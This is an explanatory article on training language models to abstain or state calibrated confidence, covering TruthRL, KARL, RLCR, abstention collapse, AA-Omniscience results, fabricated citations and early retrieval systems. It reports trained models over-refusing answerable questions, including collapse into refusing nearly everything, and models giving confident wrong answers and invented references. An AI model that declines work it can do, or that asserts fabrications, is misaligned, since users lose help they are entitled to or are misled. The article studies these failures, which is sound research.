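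All these methods need a rule for what counts as knowing, and the choice matters a great deal. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and the University of Virginia, used a much more generous rule in its version of R-Tuning. It sampled 256 answers to each question and labelled the question unknown only if every answer was wrong. The table shows the calculated chance that a question would be labelled "known" under three rules if a model gets it right 90%, 50% or 1% of the time.

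| Rule for "known" | Right 90% of the time | Right 50% of the time | Right 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, and it is right (Zhang and colleagues) | 90% | 50% | 1% |
| Ten answers, all right (Cheng and colleagues) | 35% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 256 answers, at least one right (Wei and colleagues) | 100% | 100% | 92% |

The strict rule usually trains a model to decline a question that it would answer correctly nine times in ten, while the generous rule trains it to answer questions that it nearly always gets wrong.

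### Why fixed labels work poorly

Even the generous rule made the model abstain too often. Wei and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B with questions from CRAG, a collection of factual questions. Without access to documents, the model's share of wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 39.5%, but its share of right answers fell from 40.1% to 25.8%, a loss of nearly three right answers for every error avoided.

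The habit of declining can also spread to subjects where the model has no reason to decline. When the team gave school maths problems to a model trained this way, it abstained on 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%, down from 83% before this training. A comparison in *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect with science questions. A Llama model fine-tuned on fixed labels from another set of questions fell from 81.7% correct to 10.3%, and declined to answer 87.8%. These models seem to have learned more about abstaining often than about recognising what they didn't know.

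Another problem is that the labels describe the model before training, and training changes which questions it can answer. When Gao and colleagues rewarded a Llama model only for right answers, its accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, rose from 38.7% to 56.3%. Many "unknown" labels from before that training would be out of date, and using them would teach the model to withhold answers it could now give.

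Wei and colleagues saw signs of this in reinforcement learning when they gave a model an extra reward for abstaining on questions that had been labelled unknown in advance. Its score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, fell from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the fall to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed. Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem because the model produces new answers throughout training, and these show which questions it can currently answer.

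### Rewarding right answers alone removes abstention

The usual reward in reinforcement learning for reasoning shares a flaw with right-or-wrong tests, which is that "I don't know" scores the same as an error. Gao and colleagues measured the effect on Natural Questions for two models of about the same size.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
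| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |

Both models became more accurate and stopped abstaining. Llama had rarely abstained before, so its errors fell as its accuracy rose. Qwen had abstained on about a third of the questions. Once it answered every question, its correct answers rose by 14 percentage points, but its errors rose by 18.5.

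*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning also made models more likely to give confident answers to maths problems that look normal but can't be solved. Making 10% of the training problems unsolvable largely countered this with little loss of accuracy, but making 50% unsolvable could make models worse at solvable problems.

### A separate score for abstaining

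TruthRL gives a right answer +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. It uses an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of replies to the same question and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. The result is the reply's advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward of reply *i*, *G* is the number of replies in the group and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

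Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right three times, wrong four times and abstains once. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, the average reward is (3 − 4 + 0)/8 = −0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.93. The abstention scored slightly above average, so its advantage is 0.125/0.93 = +0.13. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the abstention gets −1, the average is −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.97.

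| Reply | Number | Reward, three scores | Advantage, three scores | Reward, right or wrong | Advantage, right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | +1 | +1.21 | +1 | +1.29 |
| Wrong | 4 | −1 | −0.94 | −1 | −0.77 |
| Abstained | 1 | 0 | +0.13 | −1 | −0.77 |

Three-level scoring makes abstaining slightly more likely here, while right-or-wrong scoring discourages it as much as a wrong answer. If no reply in the group is right, right-or-wrong scoring gives every reply the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question. Abstaining can therefore never have a positive advantage under right-or-wrong scoring, which is why the model stops abstaining.

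With three scores, abstaining has a positive advantage whenever the group has more wrong answers than right ones. The model should therefore learn to answer when its chance of being right is above one half, which is also the threshold in a test with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers.

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG and compared several methods. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B without access to documents. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

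| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | −4.4 |
| Fine-tuning on true answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% | −42.2 |
| Fine-tuning with fixed "I don't know" labels | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% | −13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, right or wrong | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | −14.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, three scores | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | +22.4 |

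The three scores reduced errors by 28 points and right answers by only 1.4 points. If the model had simply become less likely to answer, it would have lost far more right answers, so it must have become better at choosing which questions to decline. The same method caused a larger loss of right answers in Qwen2.5 7B, from 30.6% to 24.9%, while errors fell from 48.1% to 8.7%.

The training also carried over to some other tasks. The model trained with three scores solved 84.6% of the school maths problems and abstained on 2.7%, whereas the model trained on fixed labels nearly stopped answering them. In another test, the team gave models retrieved documents and selected the questions that almost no method could answer. The TruthRL model declined 84.5% of these and got the rest wrong. The model trained only to be right answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

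### How large should the reward for abstaining be?

A developer can set the reward for abstaining, *r*, to something other than 0. If a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried four values of *r* on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". They trained Granite 3.3 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion).

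| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0% |

Neither model abstained at a reward of −0.5 (top row), as expected, because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time and abstaining is therefore never better than guessing. As the reward rose, Qwen3 became steadily more cautious, while Granite went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining. Granite abstained too much even by the rule it was trained on, since about 70% of the answers it still gave at a reward of 0 were right, and answering scores better than abstaining at +0.3 when more than 65% of answers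 are right. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences between rows mean little, but Granite's jump is far too large to be chance.

The reward had no such effect on open-ended maths problems. Before training, Granite said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of them, so the reward for abstaining almost never applied. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model produces, and the trained model never abstained.

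Jha and colleagues dealt with this by first fine-tuning the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model abstained on 39% of the maths problems and got 35% right and 26% wrong. The model trained without this step got 66% right and 34% wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, the cautious model scores 9 points per 100 questions against 32 for the other model, even though it looks more honest. It still scores lower if an error loses 3 points. In this case, the initial fine-tuning lowered accuracy too much for the abstentions to make up for it.

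### Rewards that depend on the question

Gao and colleagues argue that fixed scores push a model towards abstention before it has learned which questions it can answer. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. Abstaining has a positive advantage in all of these groups if it scores even slightly higher than an error. When they trained Llama with TruthRL's scores and 64 questions in each batch, it soon abstained on every question. Every reply then had the same reward, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped. They call this the abstention trap.

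Their method, KARL, uses each group of replies to estimate what the model currently knows. If at least one reply is right, the question counts as solvable, and an abstention scores −1, the same as an error. If none is right, an abstention scores +1. Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use this reward and the other half use one that rewards only right answers, which lets the model improve its recall without learning to abstain too often. In the second, all questions use the KARL reward, and the model learns to decline those it still gets wrong.

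*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller change. It keeps TruthRL's scores but adds 1 − 2*p̂* to the advantage of each abstention, where *p̂* is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right. This encourages abstention on questions the model usually gets wrong and discourages it on those it usually gets right. Pan and colleagues first tried to build this into the reward, but that changed the group's average reward, which weakened the advantage of right answers on hard questions, and accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

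The methods differ most on questions that a model sometimes gets right. The table gives the calculated advantage of an abstention in different groups of eight replies.

| Group | Right or wrong | TruthRL | TIAR | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 right, 1 wrong, 1 abstained | −1.73 | −0.90 | −1.61 | −1.73 |
| 3 right, 4 wrong, 1 abstained | −0.77 | +0.13 | +0.28 | −0.77 |
| 0 right, 7 wrong, 1 abstained | 0 | +2.65 | +3.65 | +2.65 |
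| 8 abstained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, TruthRL and TIAR encourage abstention because the model is wrong more often than right. KARL discourages it because three right answers show that the model can answer the question. KARL should therefore produce more right answers and more errors than TruthRL, as Gao and colleagues found on Natural Questions. The last two columns are calculated from their results, in points per 100 questions.

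| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 | −7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 | −110.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthRL | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 | −3.4 |
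| Qwen2.5 7B | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 | −46.3 |

KARL had the best result for both models on the paper's reliability score, which gives considerable credit for answering. Penalizing errors can change the ranking. For Llama, KARL is slightly ahead at a penalty of 1 and behind at 3. For Qwen, TruthRL is ahead at both, although it lost nearly half of the model's right answers. Neither method is better in general, and the choice depends on how much harm an error does.

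KARL has a clearer advantage on subjects outside the training data, where both methods made the models more cautious but TruthRL lost more correct answers. On biomedical questions, TruthRL lowered Llama's accuracy from 55.8% to 39.0%, while KARL raised it to 57.7%. Errors fell from 43.9% to 4.0% with TruthRL and to 9.5% with KARL. On a varied set of hard reasoning tasks, TruthRL lowered Llama's accuracy from 64.3% to 53.4%, while KARL lowered it only to 62.5%.

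KARL needed both of its stages. Without the second, Llama answered 50.6% of questions correctly but 31.4% incorrectly. When the first stage rewarded only correct answers for every question, Llama stopped abstaining altogether. The second stage could not restore abstention because the model no longer produced any abstentions to reward.

The evidence for TIAR is weaker. Pan and colleagues trained each model once, on 656 questions, and measured how well it chose when to abstain on 31 question sets. TIAR did better than TruthRL on 17 of them. A version with the adjustment cut to 0.3 of its full size did much worse on some sets than versions with the full adjustment or none, so results may vary too much between training runs for a single run to show a small improvement.

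All these methods train a fixed risk tolerance into the model. Pan and colleagues describe an alternative by Wu and colleagues in which the user states a risk level *t* and an abstention scores 2*t* − 1. By the arithmetic above, answering then has the higher expected score when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. Earlier, Cheng and colleagues tried putting a confidence level in the question during supervised fine-tuning, so that one model could answer more or less cautiously on request.

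### Why a model can stop answering altogether

Small batches are not the only cause of the abstention trap. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how a scoring rule that is right for a perfectly rational test-taker can lead a model in training to refuse everything.

Suppose a model attempts a question with probability *a* and would be right with probability *q*, and a wrong answer costs *λ* points. Write *v* for the model's internal preference for answering, which determines *a*, and *v*<sub>0</sub> for its value before training. Reinforcement learning usually includes an anchor, a penalty of strength *β* for moving away from the original model. In the simplest case, training changes *v* in proportion to

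$$a(1-a)\,\bigl[(1+\lambda)q - \lambda - \beta(v - v_0)\bigr]$$

The first part of the bracket, (1 + *λ*)*q* − *λ*, is the expected score for answering. The last part is the anchor, which should pull the model back if it drifts too far. But *a*(1 − *a*) multiplies both parts, and this factor falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. The reward and the anchor therefore both have less power to bring the model back as it gets closer to total refusal.

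This matters because the same parameters affect the model's preference for answering every question. If the model could adjust that preference for each question separately, it would stop answering only the questions it gets wrong. Instead, if the training set has enough questions on which answering loses points, training lowers the preference for answering all questions, including those the model knows. The average reward still rises from a negative value towards zero, so a developer who watches only that number will think training is going well.

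Che and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5 1.5B. They selected 500 questions that the model answered very accurately, then trained it on a mixture of other easy and hard questions. In all three runs, its median probability of attempting the 500 questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 when the team removed the effect of the rewards on hard questions, so the hard questions had caused the drop. A model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps and began to answer again after more than 6,000 steps, but the team ran this experiment only once.

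GRPO can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty for wrong answers, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which grows with the penalty. If seven of eight replies abstain and one is wrong, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A developer may set the penalty to 9 so that the model answers only when it is at least 90% sure, but once the model rarely answers, this has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the threshold moves to 50%.

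To cause a collapse, these experiments used training mixtures on which a model that answers every question loses points on average. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL and TIAR avoided the collapse because their training questions probably did not meet this condition. KARL's results fit this explanation, since Llama began with more wrong answers than right ones on Natural Questions and collapsed there. A developer can check for this condition before training by scoring the model's answers under the planned penalty.

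### Training confidence instead of refusal

A model can also answer every question and state its confidence, leaving the decision about whether to show the answer until later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models this way with a method called RLCR. The model reasons, gives an answer and then states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of its confidence:

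$$R = \text{correct} - (c - \text{correct})^2$$

This subtracts the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\bigr] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The second term is smallest when *c* equals *p*, so the model's expected reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. When the stated confidence equals *p*, the expected reward is *p*<sup>2</sup>, which grows with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

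The logarithmic score, another common proper rule, can give a higher reward for an answer the model knows is wrong than for its best attempt, because the penalty has no limit. If it replaced the squared error, a model that honestly reported 60% confidence would receive an average reward of about −0.07, but it could receive 0 by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper rule with a limited penalty avoids this problem if the reward for a correct answer is large enough.

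Researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs to make it harder for the model to be sure of the answer, then tested the model on six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
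|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right or wrong, plus a second model that predicts errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The second row shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can remove all the useful information from a model's confidence. An accuracy of 63% with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50 means that the model gave nearly every answer a confidence of almost 100%. RLCR kept almost all the accuracy and made the confidence informative. It also worked better than training a second model to spot the errors.

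The model's calibration was nearly perfect only on the kind of question it had trained on. On the other sets, the calibration error was still 21 percentage points. Discrimination carried over much better, with an AUROC of 0.68, so the model's confidence scores were still useful for judging which answers were more likely to be right. But a developer would have to choose a new confidence threshold for each kind of question.

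Che and colleagues recommend a similar reward to fix collapse. The model must always answer and report its confidence during training, so it can't drift into refusing everything. The developer sets the confidence threshold for refusing only when the model is in use, and can change it without retraining. Che and colleagues also advise giving correctness more weight than RLCR does. With equal weights, the expected reward is *p*<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the probability of a correct answer. This is almost flat near zero, so a model that is nearly always wrong gains little reward from a small improvement. Doubling the weight on correctness makes the expected reward *p* + *p*<sup>2</sup>, which increases noticeably even near zero.

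This reward raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answer rate from 47% to about 80% of questions, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%, on the same kind of mixture that had caused the collapse. The confidence in these experiments came from a simple readout of the model's internal activity. Che and colleagues have not tested the reward on confidence that a model states in words, the kind that RLCR trains and chatbot users can see.

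## How often do current models admit that they do not know?

Most of these training experiments used small open models. Outsiders can't retrain the leading chatbots in this way, but they can test how these chatbots respond when they lack an answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a test for this called AA-Omniscience.

### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones. The team also tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard. One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8).

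The models have no search tool or documents, so they must rely on what they learned in training. They are instructed to reply with just the answer, but to say clearly if they don't know it, because that is better than getting it wrong.

A grading model then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the requested detail, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply counts as not attempted if the tested model says it isn't certain of the value without checking a source, or if it says it doesn't know who proposed an idea but names two people who might have. SimpleQA grades hedged guesses more strictly.

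If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted replies, the two main measures are

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is equivalent to scoring with a penalty of 1 point per error. A score of zero means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones.

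The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all its replies. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and the other 10 wrong therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only a tenth of its replies are wrong.

### Results at launch

When the test came out in November 2025, only 3 of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. The table shows four of the 36. The shares of wrong and other replies, and the net scores of the last three models, are calculated from the published figures.

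| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | about −10 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score because it gave fewer wrong answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, got fewer than half as many questions right as GPT-5 but had a better net score.

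A model that declined every question would have scored higher than Haiku. It would have scored zero and taken fourth place, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

Among open models, larger ones tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. General ability was also a poor predictor of hallucination rates. The launch announcement for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, beat larger and newer Kimi K2 models on net score because it guessed less. This result would be expected if a model's willingness to abstain depends more on its post-training than on how much it knows.

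These figures are weak evidence of how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use, because the questions are meant to be answerable only by experts. The questions are also all in English, and GPT-5 helped write them, which might favour other models from the same family.

### The leading models in late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy and published the rest as version 1.1. This change alone lowered most models' scores, so scores from 2025 and 2026 are not directly comparable. But the highest net score on 1 November 2026 was 54, compared with an earlier high of 4.8 on the easier set. The best models have clearly improved, though the size of the improvement is uncertain.

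Memorised test questions probably don't explain it. Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of the original questions, which developers could have used in training, and kept the rest private. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that 86 models did, on average, only 0.2 points worse on the public questions than on the private ones.

The page lists the top three models on each measure. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Opus 5.5 is second with 48, and Claude Fable 5.1 is third with 46. Fable 5.1 also has the highest accuracy, 68%.

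The missing figures follow from the definitions. If *s* is the net score as a fraction, *h* the hallucination rate and *c* now the share of right answers, the share of wrong answers is *h*(1 − *c*), so

$$s = c - h(1 - c) \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{s + h}{1 + h}$$

For Carbon, this gives (0.54 + 0.11)/1.11, or about 59% right. For Fable 5.1, the share of wrong answers is 68 − 46 = 22%.

| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate |
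|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

(The first row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It isn't among the top three on net score, so its score is at most 46. By the same formula, it got at most about 48% of the questions right, and it gave a partial answer or none to at least about half.

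Google and Anthropic have changed places since the launch, so a company's reputation for cautious or reckless models can evidently go out of date within a year. In 2025, Anthropic had the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had more than three times the rate of Claude 4.5 Haiku. Now Google has the two lowest rates, while Anthropic's most accurate model gives a wrong answer to more than two-thirds of the questions it doesn't get right.

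### Which model is more honest, and which is more useful?

Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Whether the extra right answers are worth the extra errors depends on whether the user checks the answers. A lawyer who asks for the name of a case and looks it up before citing it loses a minute to each error, and may prefer Fable 5.1. A nurse who asks for a maximum dose and acts on the reply would be much safer with Carbon.

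The penalty for errors expresses this choice as a number. The table shows each model's calculated score per 100 questions at different penalties, and the confidence threshold each penalty implies.

| Points lost per error | Answering pays above | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 59 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 56 | 57 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 90% | 18 | −130 |

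The two models score the same at a penalty of about 0.54, equivalent to a confidence threshold of 35%. Jackson and colleagues suggested that a future version of the test might use a penalty of 0.5, so that a model that refuses every question would no longer rank so high. That change would reduce Carbon's clear lead to a near tie. Argon could overtake Carbon only if the penalty for an error were roughly 4 points or more.

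It is harder to say which model is more honest, because an honest model also conveys how sure it is, and the test's instructions leave little room for that. A model that is 60% sure must either give the bare answer or decline. The instructions also don't state the penalty, so the model can't know how much confidence is enough. Counting only full answers, Fable 5.1 is right about 76% of the time when it answers and Carbon about 93%. An average of 76% could come from a model that is honestly confident in every answer, or from one that knows most of the answers well and guesses blindly at the rest. Telling these apart would require knowing the model's confidence in each answer.

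The hallucination rate isn't conclusive either, because it can rise when a model learns more. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 33%, because it answered wrongly on 20 of the 60 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline, it gets 70 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its rate doubles to 67%, although it gives the same number of wrong answers. This effect may explain some of the difference between Fable 5.1's 69% and Carbon's 11%, since Fable 5.1 has fewer questions left to abstain on.

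The number of wrong answers doesn't have this flaw, and Fable 5.1 gives more than four times as many as Carbon. A reader can therefore more safely trust Carbon's answers on these questions. The scores don't measure how often Carbon declines a question it could have answered correctly. Repeating the questions with an instruction to guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini, would show whether Carbon mostly declines questions it would get wrong.

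### Questions without a definite answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has one short correct answer. People also ask chatbots questions that have no correct answer, or that leave out essential information, such as how long a flight takes without saying where it starts. A model can decline these just by detecting the problem with the question, without knowing which facts it lacks.

In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta tested whether 20 leading models would abstain from answering when they should. The questions came from 20 datasets and included unsolved problems, questions with missing details or false premises, and requests for information that had gone out of date. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason made them worse, reducing abstention by 24% on average. The decline appeared even in maths and science,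 the subjects such training concentrates on. A carefully written instruction helped in practice, but Kirichenko and colleagues did not think it fixed the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

The loss of abstention after reasoning training is consistent with the experiments in which rewarding only right answers removed it. The 2025 results don't describe the leading models of late 2026, but Nguyen and colleagues' tests of ten open models showed that smaller models still have the weakness. A model with a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience may therefore still fail to notice a faulty question.

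### The decline of invented references

Invented references to books and articles are probably the best-known hallucinations. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, put the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely made up a citation. The earlier finding about fake citations was one of 50 widely cited findings about language models that they retested on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They call a finding "expired" if the trend across models has reduced the effect to a fifth of its original size or less, as it has for fake citations. An expired effect could still be as high as 11%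 here, a fifth of the original 55%, but Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads their results as showing that the best models are at or near zero, while some others still invent references.

*Nature* reported the analysis in November 2026. The analysis appeared as a blog post without peer review, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*.

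The findings on citations may not extend to hallucination as a whole, because in the same analysis Queen and Zou class hallucinations in specialised subjects and made-up software package names as weakened rather than expired. A fall in fake citations also does not prove that models have become better at recognising their own ignorance. A model can avoid inventing references by remembering more real ones, or by citing only famous works, without having to notice what it does not know.

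Fake references are becoming more common in scientific papers. An audit in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. It counted a reference as fabricated if its title did not appear in any of four large databases. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, the rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. A second study by the Columbia team, published in November 2026, covered 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computer science. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*, the study found fake references in one in 435 papers in early 2026, up from one in 1,600 in 2023.

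*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in preprints and published papers, and conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 invented references. That is 36 times the number the *Lancet* audit found in just over three years, although both checked similar numbers of references. The totals evidently depend heavily on which papers the researchers include and how they identify a fake. The upward trend is much more certain, because all three studies found it.

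The total number of invented references can rise even as the rate per citation falls. If models invent references a tenth as often but researchers use them for twenty times as many citations, the number of fakes doubles. Topaz adds that many people use older models. Papers also typically take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication. The fakes that the audits found in early 2026 therefore came mostly from models available in 2025, and the audits end too early to measure the effect of models from late 2026.

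## Why did the pursuit of honesty lead to search tools, and what did they require?

Learning to abstain helps a model give fewer wrong answers, but it doesn't teach the model new right ones. TruthRL, for example, sharply reduced Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers, but the model's right answers also fell slightly. Someone who asks which Dutch player scored against Argentina is better off with "I don't know" than with a wrong name, but still doesn't have the answer.

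Retrieval can supply knowledge the model lacks. If a search tool puts a match report into the model's input, the model only has to read the name "Wout Weghorst" from it. Search can also find facts newer than the training text, and it gives the reader a source to check. Researchers first built retrieval systems to do better on factual tasks. From 2021, some of them also wanted answers that were more truthful or easier to verify.

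### Retrieval began as a way to answer more questions

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which combined a pretrained language model with a separate, searchable store of text. Their main reason was performance, since language models did worse than specialised systems on tasks that depend heavily on facts. But they also named two unsolved problems that matter for honesty: showing where a model's answer comes from, and updating what the model knows.

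Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, give the formula that such systems use to choose passages:

$$p(\text{passage} \mid \text{query}) \propto \exp\bigl(\text{embed}(\text{passage}) \cdot \text{embed}(\text{query})\bigr)$$

Here "embed" turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Training gives related texts similar lists, so a relevant passage gets a high total. If there are only two passages, with totals of 3 and 1, the first gets a probability of *e*<sup>3</sup>/(*e*<sup>3</sup> + *e*<sup>1</sup>), or 88%.

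Because this calculation is differentiable, training can improve the choice of passages and the writing of the answer together. RAG models set new records on three sets of factual questions and wrote more specific and factual text than a comparable model without retrieval. In 2021, Shuster and colleagues found that retrieval made chatbots hallucinate less (*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*).

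An ordinary search engine can't be part of this kind of joint training, because the training procedure can't adjust it. The WebGPT team still used one, Bing, because it already covered a huge number of up-to-date pages and because people know how to use a search engine well, so a model could learn by imitating them.

### How WebGPT used a browser

WebGPT was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only web browser. The team included John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who later helped train GPT-3 to state its confidence. In their paper, the team presented the work mainly as a way to answer open-ended questions with paragraph-length answers. They also wrote that reducing false statements was increasingly important, and thanked Dario Amodei, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, for suggesting work on factual errors.

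At each step, the model received a written summary containing the question, part of the current page and a few other details. It replied with one command, a program carried it out, and the model received a new summary. The model had no other memory of its earlier steps.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
| Click on a link | Opens the page |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next occurrence of a piece of text |
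| Quote | Saves a passage from the page as a reference |
| Scroll, top, back | Moves around the page or returns to the previous one |
| End: answer | Stops browsing and starts the answer |
| End: nonsense or controversial | Stops without answering |

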